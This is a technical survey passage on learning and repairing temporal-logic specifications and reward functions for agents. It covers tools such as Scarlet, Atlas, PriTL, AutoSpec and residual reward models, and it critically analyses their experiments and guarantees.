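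This template has only 13 different meanings. There are 16 ways to choose the allowed steps, but four of them allow no step at the goal, so they all reject every trace and have the same meaning. Under the Occam bound, 56 random traces are enough for an error of at most 0.1, compared with 126 for all formulas of up to six nodes. Removing one operator from that larger language reduces the number much less, to 123 without U and 119 without X.

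Dropping an operator helps by excluding particular mistakes. A formula without X (the "next" operator) cannot count steps, because repeating a step of a trace never changes the formula's truth value. The learner therefore cannot return "be at the goal at the second step" or any other accident of timing, but it also cannot express a real deadline.

### A fragment that fixes the order of events

*A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) drops the "until" operator, U. It introduces a tool called Scarlet, which Bolt later outperformed. Scarlet builds its formulas from "directed" formulas, which list groups of facts in the order in which they must occur. Each group comes either exactly n steps or at least n steps after the one before it. For example, F(p ∧ q ∧ F XX ¬p) means that p and q hold together at some moment and p is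 false at some point at least two steps later.

The formula F p ∧ F q is not directed, because it doesn't specify the order of p and q, but it is equivalent to F(p ∧ F q) ∨ F(q ∧ F p). Raha and colleagues prove that every formula built from F, X, ∧ and ∨ can be rewritten in this way. Scarlet generates directed formulas of growing complexity and joins the most promising ones with ∧ and ∨. To obtain formulas with G, it swaps the positive and negative traces and negates the result. Raha and colleagues report that Scarlet constructs formulas an order of magnitude larger than earlier methods did.

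A faster search does not prevent overfitting, as the running example from Raha and colleagues shows. An office robot must empty a wastebin into a container. In the one positive trace, it spends four steps in the hallway, visits the office at the fifth step and reaches the container at the seventh. In one negative trace, it visits the container before the office, and in the other two it crosses a wet area. Raha and colleagues give F(o ∧ F X c) ∧ G¬w as a formula that fits these traces. It requires the robot to visit the office, later visit the container, and never enter the wet area.

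That formula has ten nodes. XXXX o, "be in the office at the fifth step", has five and also fits all four traces. The algorithm generates it early and, after finding a fit, looks only for smaller formulas, so it would never return the intended formula on these traces. Dropping X from the language would exclude XXXX o but still allow the intended task to be expressed, since F(o ∧ F c) ∧ G¬w is equivalent to the intended formula when the robot is in one place at a time.

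### Constraints on the shape of the formula

Templates can also allow formulas of the wrong kind. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor et al., 2024) gives an example with two processes that take turns using a shared resource. From one accepted run, a learner may return the formula "process 0 starts at its first instruction", which is useless because it is true of every run. An engineer who wants a safety rule can supply the template G(?), but the learner may fill the hole with F and return "process 0 comes back to its first instruction again and again", which is not a safety rule.

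Their tool, Atlas, accepts conditions on the formula's syntax tree, written in first-order logic. In this example, the engineer forbids temporal operators below G and asks for a formula that mentions as many of these two facts as possible: "process 0 is using the resource" and "process 1 is using the resource". Atlas returns the rule that the two are never true at the same time.

Atlas turns the problem into MaxSAT, with the labelled traces and the engineer's conditions as hard constraints. The soft constraints express preferences in order of priority, with small size last by default. Zhang and colleagues compared Atlas with two other tools on 138 problems, with a limit of 180 seconds each. Neider and Gavran's learner, Flie, cannot express the constraints, so it listed formulas that fit the traces until it reached an expected one. LTLSketcher accepts templates, but Zhang and colleagues gave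 it only one attempt with the closest template it could express, which was empty for the repair problems.

| Task | Problems | Atlas | Flie | LTLSketcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for two processes sharing a resource | 30 | 30 | 2 | 0 |
| A safety rule for a voting machine | 10 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Adding a requirement to a robot-arm specification | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Loosening a safety rule | 78 | 53 | 30 | 11 |

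These results show that the right constraint can make a formula findable, but not how often a designer would choose that constraint, because the researchers knew the expected formulas and wrote the constraints to match. They expect people without training in logic to find the constraints hard to write. They also acknowledge that they built the problems to demonstrate the method, and they did not test the formulas on new traces.

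### Formulas compared with automata

Temporal logic is itself a restriction, because finite automata can express everything that LTLf can, and more. In *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, Camacho and McIlraith (2019) claim that learning an LTLf formula takes exponentially fewer examples than learning an automaton.

The number of formulas of size N is exponential in N, so if every new example eliminates at least one remaining candidate, an exponential number of examples is enough to identify the formula. By contrast, Dana Angluin's L\*, the standard algorithm for learning automata, needs a number of queries that grows with the number of states, and the smallest automaton for a formula of size N can have doubly exponentially many states.

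Both figures are upper bounds, so comparing them does not prove that automata need more data. But any sample fits a tree-shaped automaton with one state per recorded step, plus two, so a learner that returns the smallest automaton cannot recover a target with S states until the sample contains about S steps. LTLf therefore has an advantage when the intended behaviour has a short formula but a very large automaton.

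Camacho and McIlraith tested their learner on six small formulas over three propositions, such as p U q. The learner proposed a formula, and a program that knew the target answered with a trace that the proposal misclassified, until the two were equivalent. This took between 5 and 11 traces, while the smallest samples that determine the corresponding automata contained between 22 and 42. These automata had only three or four states, so the doubly exponential growth does not explain the difference. The experiment tested a different advantage: a formula can refer to p alone, whereas an automaton learner treats each of the eight combinations of the three propositions as an unrelated symbol and has to see what each one does in each state. The comparison also favours LTLf because only its learner received counterexamples chosen to correct its current guess.

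For larger formulas (up to 11 nodes), the number of counterexamples grew roughly in proportion to formula size, far more slowly than the exponential bound.

Camacho and McIlraith also tested their formulas on new traces, which the main benchmark studies of small formulas did not do. In a simulated workshop, an agent assembles five orders and ships them in one of four fixed sequences, each treated as a separate behaviour. The learner was given K of the 1,000 runs of each behaviour and had to recognize one behaviour among the others. It was about as accurate as a neural network, which reached 48% with K = 1, 96% with K = 3 and 99.8% with K = 10.

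The formulas usually had only three nodes and did not describe the target behaviour. One with a perfect score required order 5 to remain unshipped until a certain number of stacks was available. This condition happens to distinguish the four behaviours in this workshop, but an agent could learn to satisfy it without shipping the orders in the intended sequence.

### Learning from whole policies

When the examples are trained agents, a specification can also tell their behaviours apart without describing the task. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Roy, Pote and colleagues, 2025) presents PriTL, a tool that learns formulas such as P>0.9[F a], meaning that the agent reaches a with probability above 0.9. Each example is a policy together with its environment, and a model checker computes the probability that the policy satisfies a given formula. PriTL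 searches for a formula whose probability is higher under every positive policy than under any negative one, by a margin of more than 0.05, and sets the threshold in the middle of that gap. It limits formulas to a chosen size and to two levels of nested temporal operators.

Roy and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies on an eight-by-eight grid representing a frozen lake, with campsites a and b and holes h. In each test, they trained ten positive policies on a correct task and ten negative ones on a less precise or different task.

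| Correct task | Task or tasks of the negative policies | Learned formula, without thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| F a ∧ G¬h | F a | G¬h |
| F a ∧ G¬h | F a; G¬h | ¬h U a |
| FG a ∧ G¬h | F a ∧ G¬h | FG a, or GF a |
| GF a ∧ GF ¬a ∧ G¬h | FG a ∧ G¬h | GF ¬a |
| F a ∧ F b ∧ G¬h | F a ∧ G¬h; F b ∧ G¬h | F a ∧ F b |

In the first row, the learned formula omits the campsite because all 20 policies were trying to reach it. Roy and colleagues want formulas that explain differences between policies, and G¬h does that. But an agent trained on G¬h alone could stand still. Adding negative policies that avoided the holes without heading for the campsite brought the campsite proposition, a, back into the formula.

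A template can restore the missing part without more examples. If the negative policies came from the designer's original specification, the learner can keep that specification and add the learned formula to it. In the first row, the result, F a ∧ G¬h, is the correct task. In the third row, adding FG a also gives the correct task. In the fourth row, the combination is impossible to satisfy, because the original requires the agent to stay at the campsite forever from some point on and the learned formula requires it to keep leaving. The template can produce the correct task only if that task keeps every demand of the original, which is not the case in the fourth row.

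Roy and colleagues compared near-optimal policies with weaker ones for the same task. Small samples produced coarser formulas, even though each example included exact probabilities, which give far more information than one labelled run. When the task was to visit a and then b, ten policies yielded F b, and larger samples yielded F a ∧ F b, which still omits the order. For the task GF a ∧ F b, PriTL returned only F b from samples of up to 40 policies, and returned both parts from samples of 50 or more.

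### Templates from a verbal explanation

A designer who cannot write a template may still be able to explain the task in words. The method of Gupta and colleagues, implemented in a tool called Janaka, uses a language model to turn that explanation into a template:

1. The language model receives the explanation, some acceptable traces and notes on LTL syntax, and proposes five formulas.
2. Janaka scores how well each formula fits the traces. The scores come in degrees, so a formula can count as nearly right.
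3. If no formula scores high enough, Janaka takes the best ones and replaces randomly chosen nodes with holes.
4. An optimization program fills the holes with the operators and propositions that give the highest score.

Gupta and colleagues tested this on 17 formulas, using ChatGPT 4. They generated traces from each formula and wrote a matching description by hand. They judged that the final formula expressed the original intent in 16 of the 17 cases, and that the repair step had improved the language model's formula in 12. Without the description, the language model produced nothing useful, and without the model's template, the optimizer found no useful formula in the time allowed. Adding traces to the description improved the model's formulas in 10 cases.

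The grading was generous. One description concerns a home security system: if a window or door opens, the system must from the next moment check for motion until it identifies an intruder, and eventually sound an alarm. One repaired formula for this task is

G((a ∨ b) → F(G c → (d ∧ F e))),

where a and b mean that a window or door opens, c that the system is checking for motion, d that it has identified an intruder and e that it sounds the alarm. It received 5 points out of 5. Yet it accepts a run in which a window opens and nothing else ever happens. If the system never checks for motion, "G c" is false, which makes the inner implication true. All the traces were positive, so none of them could expose a formula that accepts too much.

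Language models have improved a great deal since this experiment, and current ones may translate such descriptions correctly on the first attempt. The repair step would still have the same weakness, because it would receive only acceptable traces.

### When the intended formula is outside the language

Suppose the robot's owner intends ¬w U g, so that wet floor no longer matters once the robot reaches the goal. The template F g ∧ G(condition) cannot express this, but the learner still finds F g ∧ G¬w, which fits all three labels. If the goal is dry, no other formula in the template fits them, so an exhaustive search would return a unique answer and make the wrong formula look certain.

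F g ∧ G¬w misjudges 6 of the 27 three-step traces, so ten random traces would expose the error with a probability of 92%. But if episodes end when the robot reaches the goal, none of its runs will expose the error.

The problem surfaces at once if the person labels {g}{w} as acceptable, because no formula in the template then fits all the labels. The traces {g}{w} and {w}{g} consist of the same two steps, and both visit the goal. The template cannot refer to the order of steps, so every formula in it treats the two traces alike. A mislabeled trace would also leave the template with no fitting formula, so the person should confirm both labels before the designer changes the language.

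A designer can look for such a trace instead of waiting for one to turn up. A second search in a wider language may return a different formula, and the person can then label a trace that satisfies only one of the two. For F g ∧ G¬w and ¬w U g, the shortest such trace is {g}{w}.

Failing to find a fitting formula is evidence that the language has none only if the search covered the whole language. A timeout is not such evidence, and neither is a failed search by Scarlet, which keeps only the most promising candidates. PriTL searches exhaustively for single formulas within its limits. Roy and colleagues used it to compare two versions of a protocol by which two parties exchange secrets. It returned a formula about which party learns the other's secrets first when there were up to five secrets, but no formula when there were six or seven.

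The limit responsible was probably the required margin of 0.05 between the probabilities for the two versions. The last threshold that PriTL reported was 0.97, halfway between those probabilities. Since no probability exceeds 1, the gap was at most about 0.06, barely above the margin. The two versions probably still differed in the same way, but by too little to meet the margin. Lowering it would be a better response than adding operators.

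Other languages almost always contain a formula that fits the sample. With X and the Boolean operators, a learner can describe any finite sample step by step, so when an operator is missing, the learner returns a wrong formula instead of failing. In the benchmark by Bathie and colleagues, Scarlet solved more than half of the "until" tasks, although its language has no U. The remaining operators cannot in general replace U, so many of those formulas must disagree with the intended one on some trace outside the sample.

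If the smallest formula that fits the examples keeps growing as longer traces are added, the language may be unable to express the intended task. Suppose the owner wants the robot to press a switch an even number of times. A two-state automaton expresses this, but no LTLf formula does, so each batch of longer traces would force the learner to use a larger formula. If the language could express the task, the size of the smallest formula that fits would eventually stop increasing.

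The usual remedy is to widen the language in stages, but the next stage has to add what was missing. Allowing temporal operators inside the robot's condition would not help, because any trace that satisfies G(condition) still satisfies it after its first steps are removed. If F g ∧ G(condition) accepts {g}{w}{g}, as the owner would want, then it also accepts the remainder {w}{g}, which the owner rejects. The designer has to drop the G and use F g ∧ ψ, where ψ can be any formula. This template covers every strengthening of F g, including ¬w U g.

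The wider template needs more labels. After the first three labels and the acceptance of {g}{w}, it still admits F g ∧ ¬w, which forbids w only at the first step. The person must also reject ∅{w}{g}, after which ¬w U g is one of the smallest choices for ψ that fit. The Occam bound also requires more traces when the learner needs the wider template. If the designer plans both stages in advance, gives them equal weight and limits ψ to four nodes, the bound requires 63 random traces for an error of at most 0.1 when a formula from the first stage fits, and 95 when the learner has to go on to the second.

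## Training experiments on repairing a logical specification by small edits

A designer who wrote a long specification probably got most of it right. The minimal-change prior therefore favors formulas close to the original among those that fit the labels. Penalties that keep a reward correction small do the same for reward functions.

The prior saves the most traces when the original formula is long. Suppose the original has ten nodes and the learner may only add a conjunct of up to three nodes over two propositions. With the operators counted earlier, there are 54 such conjuncts, so the Occam bound requires 70 random traces for an error of at most 0.1, however long the original is. Searching from scratch over all formulas of up to 14 nodes, the maximum size of the edited formula, would require about 290. The saving is useful only if the correction people want is small, and "small" can be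 defined in more than one way.

### Small in syntax or small in meaning

One measure counts edits to the syntax tree, where an edit relabels, adds or removes a node. Turning F g into ¬w U g takes three edits, which relabel F as U and add ¬ and w. If F g is written as ⊤ U g, the same repair takes only two edits, which relabel ⊤ as ¬ and add w below it. Adding the conjunct "∧ ¬w" takes three edits in either notation. The two repairs are therefore the same size if F is a primitive operator, but ¬w U g is the smaller repair if F is an abbreviation.

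The other measure counts the traces that the new formula classifies differently. The table applies both measures to the robot's original formula, F g. The table assumes a dry goal, which leaves 39 possible traces of up to three steps. Every formula in the table fits the three original labels.

| Repair of F g | Edits to the syntax tree | Traces classified differently, of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| ¬w | 2 | 13 |
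| ¬F w (equivalent to G¬w) | 2 | 17 |
| F g ∧ ¬w | 3 | 6 |
| ¬w U g | 3 | 7 |
| F g ∧ G¬w | 4 | 14 |
| F g ∧ ¬(w ∧ X(g ∧ ¬X⊤)) | 10 | 1 |

The last formula changes the meaning least, but it overfits to the one labelled run. It rejects {w}{g}, the run that the person rejected, and accepts everything else that F g accepted, including a run that crosses the same wet floor and then stays at the goal for one more step. The repairs with the fewest edits change the meaning too much, because they drop the goal. Two relabellings can turn any two-node formula with a unary operator into any other, so limiting edit distance preserves very little of a short original formula.

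Some repair tools combine the two measures. *Automated Repair of Unrealisable LTL Specifications Guided by Model Counting* (Brizzio, Cordy and colleagues, 2021) describes AuRUS, which repairs specifications that no controller can guarantee against an uncooperative environment. AuRUS mutates and recombines formulas at random, favouring candidates that a controller can guarantee and that keep many of the original's subformulas and behaviours. Every satisfiable formula has infinitely many infinite traces, so AuRUS estimates the number of behaviours up to a fixed length.

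In an example from Brizzio and colleagues, an arbiter must eventually grant every request for a shared resource, but must grant nothing while the resource is unavailable. It cannot guarantee both if the resource stays unavailable forever. One small repair adds the assumption that the resource becomes available again and again. Another replaces the rule about availability with a rule against granting both processes access at once. The two repairs mean quite different things, and Brizzio and colleagues leave the choice between them to an expert.

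Zhang and colleagues' tool, Atlas, repairs a formula from labelled traces. It keeps as many parent–child links of the original syntax tree as it can, and then makes the formula as small as possible. In one example, the designer of a robot arm specified that it should reach a green region and avoid a red one (F green ∧ G¬red). Given traces labelled by whether the arm also visited a blue region, Atlas added "∧ F blue" to the original formula.

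However, a repair can keep the original's subformulas and still drop its requirements. On the robot's three labels, the rule used by Atlas leaves a tie between F g ∧ ¬w and F g → ¬w, which both contain F g and have five nodes. The second formula means "if you are going to reach the goal, start dry", so it accepts a robot that never moves. Requiring the repair to strengthen the original would exclude this formula.

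Atlas solved its repair problems with only 4 to 16 traces each, but the traces were unusually informative because Zhang and colleagues generated the negative ones by negating one part of the intended formula. In the robot-arm task, such a trace could reach green, avoid red and miss only blue, which isolates the missing requirement. A person labeling an agent's ordinary behavior may wait a long time to see such a trace. Zhang and colleagues also did not train an agent on the repaired formulas.

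### Minimal revision of automata

In *On the Minimal Revision Problem of Specification Automata*, Kim, Fainekos and Sankaranarayanan (2014) consider a robot whose task is impossible in its environment and look for the closest task that it can perform. The specification is an automaton whose transitions carry conditions such as g ∧ ¬w. A revision may only delete literals, which are facts or negated facts such as g and ¬w, from these conditions. The distance from the original specification is the number of deleted literals.

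Deleting a literal can only make more traces acceptable, so this method can loosen a specification but could not add the robot's missing rule about wet floor. It could help if the designer had written F g ∧ G¬w and a wet patch blocked every route. The automaton for this formula has a state for "goal not yet reached", with a loop labelled ¬w and a transition labelled g ∧ ¬w to an accepting state. Deleting ¬w from the loop lets the robot cross the wet patch. Deleting g from the transition lets it stay on dry floor and never reach the goal. Both revisions delete one literal, so they are the same distance from the original, and distance can't be used to determine whether the designer would rather give up the dry floor or the goal.

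One of the examples from Kim and colleagues has the same problem. Two objects must end up in one location, the first before the second, but another rule keeps the first object out until the second has moved in, and only one object can move at a time. Their algorithm deletes the requirement that the first object reach the location. The robot then leaves that object where it is, so a revision of size one removes half of the task. A later version of the method lets users assign preference levels to the facts, which adds information that a count of literals doesn't include.

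Finding the smallest revision is NP-complete, so Kim and colleagues offer a fast approximation based on Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. They compare it with exhaustive search on 200 random problems of each of six sizes. On the largest problems, exhaustive search finished only 137 of the 200 within eight hours each, while the approximation took about two seconds on average and found an equally small revision in all 137. Across all sizes, the approximation's revision was at most a third larger than necessary on the problems that exhaustive search finished. The comparison measures only the size of the revisions, because the random problems had no user whose intentions could be compared with the result.

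### SpectRL and the four edits of AutoSpec

Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma put small edits inside a training loop. Their framework, AutoSpec, works on specifications written in SpectRL, which Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani introduced in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020). SpectRL has four constructions:

- "achieve b" means reach a state where b holds.
- "φ ensuring b" means satisfy φ while visiting only states where b holds.
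- "φ₁; φ₂" means satisfy φ₁ and then φ₂.
- "φ₁ or φ₂" means satisfy at least one of them.

The robot's full task is "achieve g ensuring ¬w". If the episode ends at the goal, this means the same as F g ∧ G¬w.

*Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (2021) shows how to turn any SpectRL specification into an abstract graph. Each vertex stands for a region of states, and each edge stands for a reach-avoid task, in which the agent must get from one region to the next while staying within a set of safe states. The graph has no cycles, and an agent satisfies the specification by following some path from the start vertex to a final one. The paper's algorithm, DiRL, trains a separate policy for each edge.

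AutoSpec takes over when an edge's policy succeeds less often than a threshold p. It samples trajectories from that policy and tries four edits to the edge u → u′:

1. **SeqRefine** shrinks regions. It reduces the target region to the part inside the convex hull of the target states that the agent reached. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region containing them, like a rubber band stretched around pins. SeqRefine also takes the last k states of each trajectory that ended somewhere unsafe and removes their convex hull from the safe states.
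2. **AddRefine** adds a waypoint. It takes the midpoint of each successful trajectory and requires the agent to pass through the convex hull of these midpoints.
3. **PastRefine** restricts the source region. It separates the starting states that led to success from those that led to failure with a hyperplane, and keeps the successful side.
4. **OrRefine** adds a detour. If another vertex also leads to u′, it adds an edge from u to that vertex.

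After each edit, AutoSpec trains a new policy for the changed edge, and it keeps the first edit that brings success above p. It tries local changes before changes to the graph's structure, which expresses a syntactic minimal-change prior. An early edit can still change the specification's meaning substantially, since SeqRefine can remove most of a target region without adding or deleting any edges.

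All four edits rely on the agent's own record of successes and failures, as judged by the original specification rather than by a person. If the designer wrote "achieve g" and forgot to exclude the wet floor, a run that reaches g across the wet floor counts as a success. AutoSpec therefore has no evidence for forbidding the wet floor unless it also makes the robot fail, and AddRefine might even place a waypoint there.

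### What the training runs found

Ambadkar and colleagues tested each edit in a simulated world of nine rooms, designed so that one particular fault would make the original specification hard to learn. They used five random seeds and evaluated each edge's policy on 1,000 runs.

| Fault in the specification or world | Edit | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal region includes a blocked room | shrink the target region | 15% | 85% |
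| The shortest route uses a dangerous narrow passage | shrink the safe region | 30% | 75% |
| The route is too long for one policy | add a waypoint | 20% | 90% |
| The goal is unreachable from part of the source region | restrict the source region | 40% | 80% |
| The direct route is blocked | add a detour | 0% by the direct route | no figure given |

The gains are large, but the two columns may not measure the same task. The nine-room world draws a goal position from the target region at the start of each episode. If the tests after the edit drew it from the smaller region, part of the rise from 15% to 85% came from no longer drawing goals in the blocked room. Similarly, when the restricted source region is an intermediate stop, the preceding policy has to reach a smaller area, so the success rate of the later edge alone overstates the benefit.

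The published algorithm also does not match the results. It keeps an edit only if success exceeds p, which the experiments set to 0.99. Followed literally, it would have discarded edits that reached 75% to 90%. Ambadkar and colleagues say they chose a demanding threshold to make successive improvements visible, so the experiments presumably applied a looser rule for keeping edits.

In a larger test with 100 rooms, the agent had to pass through one of two regions, then a third, then one of two more, and finally reach the goal. With DiRL as the learner, AutoSpec raised success from near zero to about 60%. In another test, the researchers placed the regions at random and put a door between each pair of neighbouring rooms with probability one half. Success rose from about 20% to about 60% according to the main text, but plateaued at about 50% according to the appendix. Edits raised success on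 the hardest individual steps from below 20% to above 90% according to the main text, but the figure in the appendix is 50–70% for the most common bottleneck, which appeared in four of the five worlds.

Ambadkar and colleagues calculated these end-to-end figures by measuring each edge's success rate separately and multiplying the rates along the best path. Four edges that each succeed 90% of the time give a total of 66%, which helps to explain why the total stays modest even after most edges work well. The product equals the success rate of a complete run only if each policy performs as well from wherever the previous one stops as it did in its own test. AutoSpec also used more computation in the random worlds, about 390 seconds compared with 240 for DiRL alone, because it trained four to seven additional edges. Giving DiRL the extra time would show how much of the gain came from the edits.

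Five worlds are enough to show that the procedure can work outside a hand-built example, but too few to estimate how often it works. Ambadkar and colleagues also tried a simulated robot arm with an invisible wall. They report that shrinking the first target region and restricting the second source region both helped, but give the results only as learning curves.

AutoSpec failed on the hand-built 100-room task when LSTS replaced DiRL. Shukla, Burman and colleagues designed LSTS (*Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, 2024) to learn a task from as few interactions with the environment as possible. It shifts effort between edges according to how promising they look. On this task, it spread the effort so thinly that success stayed at 0% on the edges to the last two intermediate regions and the goal. AutoSpec then had no successful trajectories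 from which to compute target regions, waypoints or good starting states, so it reported that it could not refine the specification.

Refinement from human labels has a similar weakness, because a person can only reject the runs of an agent that never does anything acceptable.

### What the soundness theorem guarantees

Ambadkar and colleagues state a theorem that each edit strengthens the specification. The proof is short for the first three edits. A trajectory that reaches part of a region has reached the region, one that stays within a smaller safe set has stayed within the larger one, and one that passes through a waypoint on the way to u′ has still reached u′. A policy that satisfies the refined specification with probability 0.8 therefore satisfies the original with probability at least 0.8.

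The proof for OrRefine has a gap. It considers only trajectories that take the detour and then continue to u′, but the new edge also allows them to continue from the detour to other vertices. For example, suppose the task has two stages:

- Reach a without touching wet floor, or reach b without using the stairs.
- Then reach c by any route, or reach d without touching wet floor.

If the step from a to c is too hard, OrRefine adds an edge from a to b, because b also leads to c. The new graph then accepts a run in which the robot takes the stairs to a, crosses wet floor to b, and continues over dry floor to d. The original task rejects this run because the robot used the stairs before reaching b and touched wet floor between a and d. The 100-room specifications avoid the problem because every vertex that could serve as a detour leads to only one other vertex. Giving each detour its own copy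 of the intermediate vertex, with u′ as its only exit, would repair the proof.

Even with that repair, soundness is a weak guarantee. A specification that no trajectory satisfies is also sound, because no trajectory can satisfy it while violating the original. AutoSpec avoids such edits by training a policy on each candidate and checking how often the policy succeeds, but this safeguard is experimental and not part of the theorem. The theorem does not guarantee that AutoSpec will find a useful edit when one exists, or that the regions it returns are the best ones. Ambadkar and colleagues argue that no method could be both sound and complete, because whether a policy reaches a region is undecidable for sufficiently general environments.

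Strengthening also cannot repair an original specification that requires the wrong thing. If the designer marked the wrong room as the goal, every refined specification still sends the agent there. Zhang and colleagues give a more realistic case, a radiation machine that must have a protective spreader in place whenever it is in X-ray mode. This rule is too strict while the machine is switching modes and the beam is off. The correct repair requires the spreader only when the machine is in X-ray mode and firing, so it must accept traces that the original rejects, which AutoSpec's definition of soundness does not allow.

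The guarantee is therefore only as good as the original specification, and it is useful if every demand in the original is correct and the only fault is a missing one. Even then, it limits what AutoSpec may accept but does not show that the added demands are the ones the designer wanted. A trained agent may exploit any gap they leave.

### Do convex hulls overfit the exploration data?

SeqRefine treats the part of a target region outside the hull as unsuitable because the agent has not reached it. With few successes, this part can be large. A new success falls outside the hull of m earlier ones exactly when it is a corner of the hull of all m + 1. If successes fall independently and evenly over a triangular region, the expected number of corners is 2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m), so the probability that the next one falls outside is

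2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) / (m + 1).

The chance that an agent's next success falls outside the hull is 53% after ten successes, 10% after 100 and 1.5% after 1,000. For an agent that succeeds in 15 of 100 sampled trajectories, it would be 41%. The states in the nine-room world have four dimensions, and a hull in four dimensions needs at least five points to have any volume.

Real successes cluster where the current policy tends to arrive, so the hull covers more of that policy's future successes and less of what a better policy could reach. AutoSpec computes the hull from a policy that has just performed badly, so the data do not show whether an unvisited corner is blocked or just unexplored.

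Hulls can also include too much. If the agent reaches target states on both sides of a trap, their hull contains the trap. If successful routes pass a wall on both sides, the hull of their midpoints may cover the wall. SeqRefine removes the hull of failure states from the safe region, so failures at opposite ends of a room can make the middle forbidden too.

Sample-size bounds measure a class's flexibility by its VC dimension. Convex regions have infinite VC dimension, like unrestricted LTL, because for any set of points on a circle, some convex region contains any chosen subset and excludes the rest. The hyperplane in PastRefine is much more constrained, since hyperplanes in four dimensions have VC dimension five. However, when the boundary between good and bad starting states curves, a hyperplane can separate them only roughly.

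Retraining after each edit catches some of these errors. A hull that closes the only safe door will lower success, and AutoSpec can reject it. A hull that excludes an acceptable corner of the goal region may raise success, because the remaining target gives the learner clearer guidance. That can be a good trade for training in a fixed environment, but the specification then wrongly rejects every run that ends in the excluded corner, even if someone later unblocks the room.

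AutoSpec refined the specification afresh in each of the random 100-room worlds, so the results show how well the procedure adapts, not whether a refined specification remains correct elsewhere. Ambadkar and colleagues also do not report how many trajectories that satisfied the original specification failed the refined one. That count would be most informative for trajectories from a different policy, because the hull already fits the policy that produced it.

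## Training experiments on correcting a reward function from few preferences

For a reward function, the counterpart of a small edit to a formula is a correction that changes the reward of a few transitions and leaves the rest alone. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write the true reward as

r(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′),

where g is whatever the proxy got wrong. This assumes nothing about the task, since some g always makes the equation true. If the proxy is right almost everywhere, g is zero almost everywhere, and learning it may take fewer preferences than learning r from scratch.

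### What one comparison leaves open

Suppose the robot's proxy gives 10 for reaching the goal and −1 for every step. A dry route takes five steps and has a return of 5. A shortcut through a puddle takes three steps and has a return of 7. The person prefers the dry route. Writing g(τ) for the sum of g over the steps of a trajectory τ, the corrected reward agrees with the person if

g(dry) − g(wet) > 2.

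That is one inequality for eight unknown numbers, one for each step of the two routes. Besides choosing which route to raise or lower, the learner can put the change on any of the steps. Each of these corrections fits:

- −3 on the step into the puddle, which deters the robot from taking that step on any route.
- −1 on each of the three steps of the shortcut, which deters it less from entering the puddle on the way to somewhere else.
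- −3 on the first step of the shortcut, which is dry. The robot can leave in another direction and still cross the puddle.
- +3 on one step of the dry route. Going back and forth over that step earns 1 per round trip, so the robot puts off arriving.

*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) accordingly treats an error-free comparison as the set of all reward functions that rank the pair correctly. Further comparisons shrink the set, but never to a single function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that two reward functions have proportional returns on all trajectories from a given start state exactly when they differ by a positive factor and by potential shaping with zero potential at that state. Neither change affects a ranking, so even if the proxy is already perfect, g = r_proxy, which doubles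 every reward, fits error-free rankings as well as g = 0 does. Unlike the choice among the four corrections above, this ambiguity is harmless in a fixed environment.

Deciding which steps earned a preference is called credit assignment, and *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that most preference-based methods do not address it. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, address it by assuming that a state's reward should be proportional to its importance. They train a model to predict how the environment will change, use it to estimate each state's importance, and push the learned rewards to match. On average, this recovered 20% more reward on a set of manipulation tasks and 15% more on a set of locomotion tasks. The importance estimates come from the environment's dynamics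 and not from the person, so a puddle that has no effect on the robot's movements might count as unimportant. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead keep a probability distribution over the possible rewards of each state–action pair, which shows how uncertain those rewards are.

Another option is to restrict g. Suppose the designer decides in advance that the correction can only be −c for each step onto wet floor. The shortcut has one such step, so the first comparison gives c > 2. If the person also prefers the shortcut to an eight-step dry detour, whose proxy return is 2, then 7 − c > 2, so c lies between 2 and 5. These two comparisons nearly determine the correction, provided that the person objected to the wet floor.

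*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) applies the same idea to a whole reward function made of weighted terms, where each preference rules out some of the possible weights. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) choose comparisons that target the features a person's earlier teaching left unclear. In simulations with few questions, this did up to 30.8% better than a standard method of choosing them.

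### Residual reward models

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to learn the correction, using the ordinary preference loss. They call the starting reward function the prior and the correction the residual. They motivate the method by assuming that the true reward follows a bell curve centred on the starting reward, so small corrections are more likely than large ones. Under this assumption, the most probable correction minimizes the preference loss plus a squared penalty on the residual.

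In practice, the method replaces the penalty with a tanh function that keeps the network's correction to the prior between −1 and 1 at every step. Unlike a penalty, this cap does not discourage corrections within that range. Because the comparisons cover segments of 50 steps, the correction can change a segment's return by up to 50. The cap also prevents the network from correcting larger errors, which is why the method rescales priors whose values vary too widely.

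Cao and colleagues trained simulated robots on eight tasks with ten random seeds each. A program that knew the true reward answered between 500 and 10,000 comparisons per run, depending on the task. They used three kinds of prior: a hand-written heuristic such as the distance from the gripper to the object, a reward function written by a language model, and one learned from demonstrations. With each kind of prior, the residual version beat PEBBLE, the method it builds on, which learns its reward from scratch. In one ablation, training on a prior alone never exceeded 60% success, while adding the residual brought success to 100%.

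These results depend on a large number of labels. When the researchers negated the heuristic prior, so that it rewarded moving away from the object, the robot still learned to press the button every time. The residual network, which takes the prior's value as an input, learned that low values were good. After about 500 comparisons, the corrected reward ranked nearly all pairs correctly. By then the labels had overridden the prior, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a prior selects among corrections when labels are scarce. On a second task, learning from the negated prior was slower than learning from scratch.

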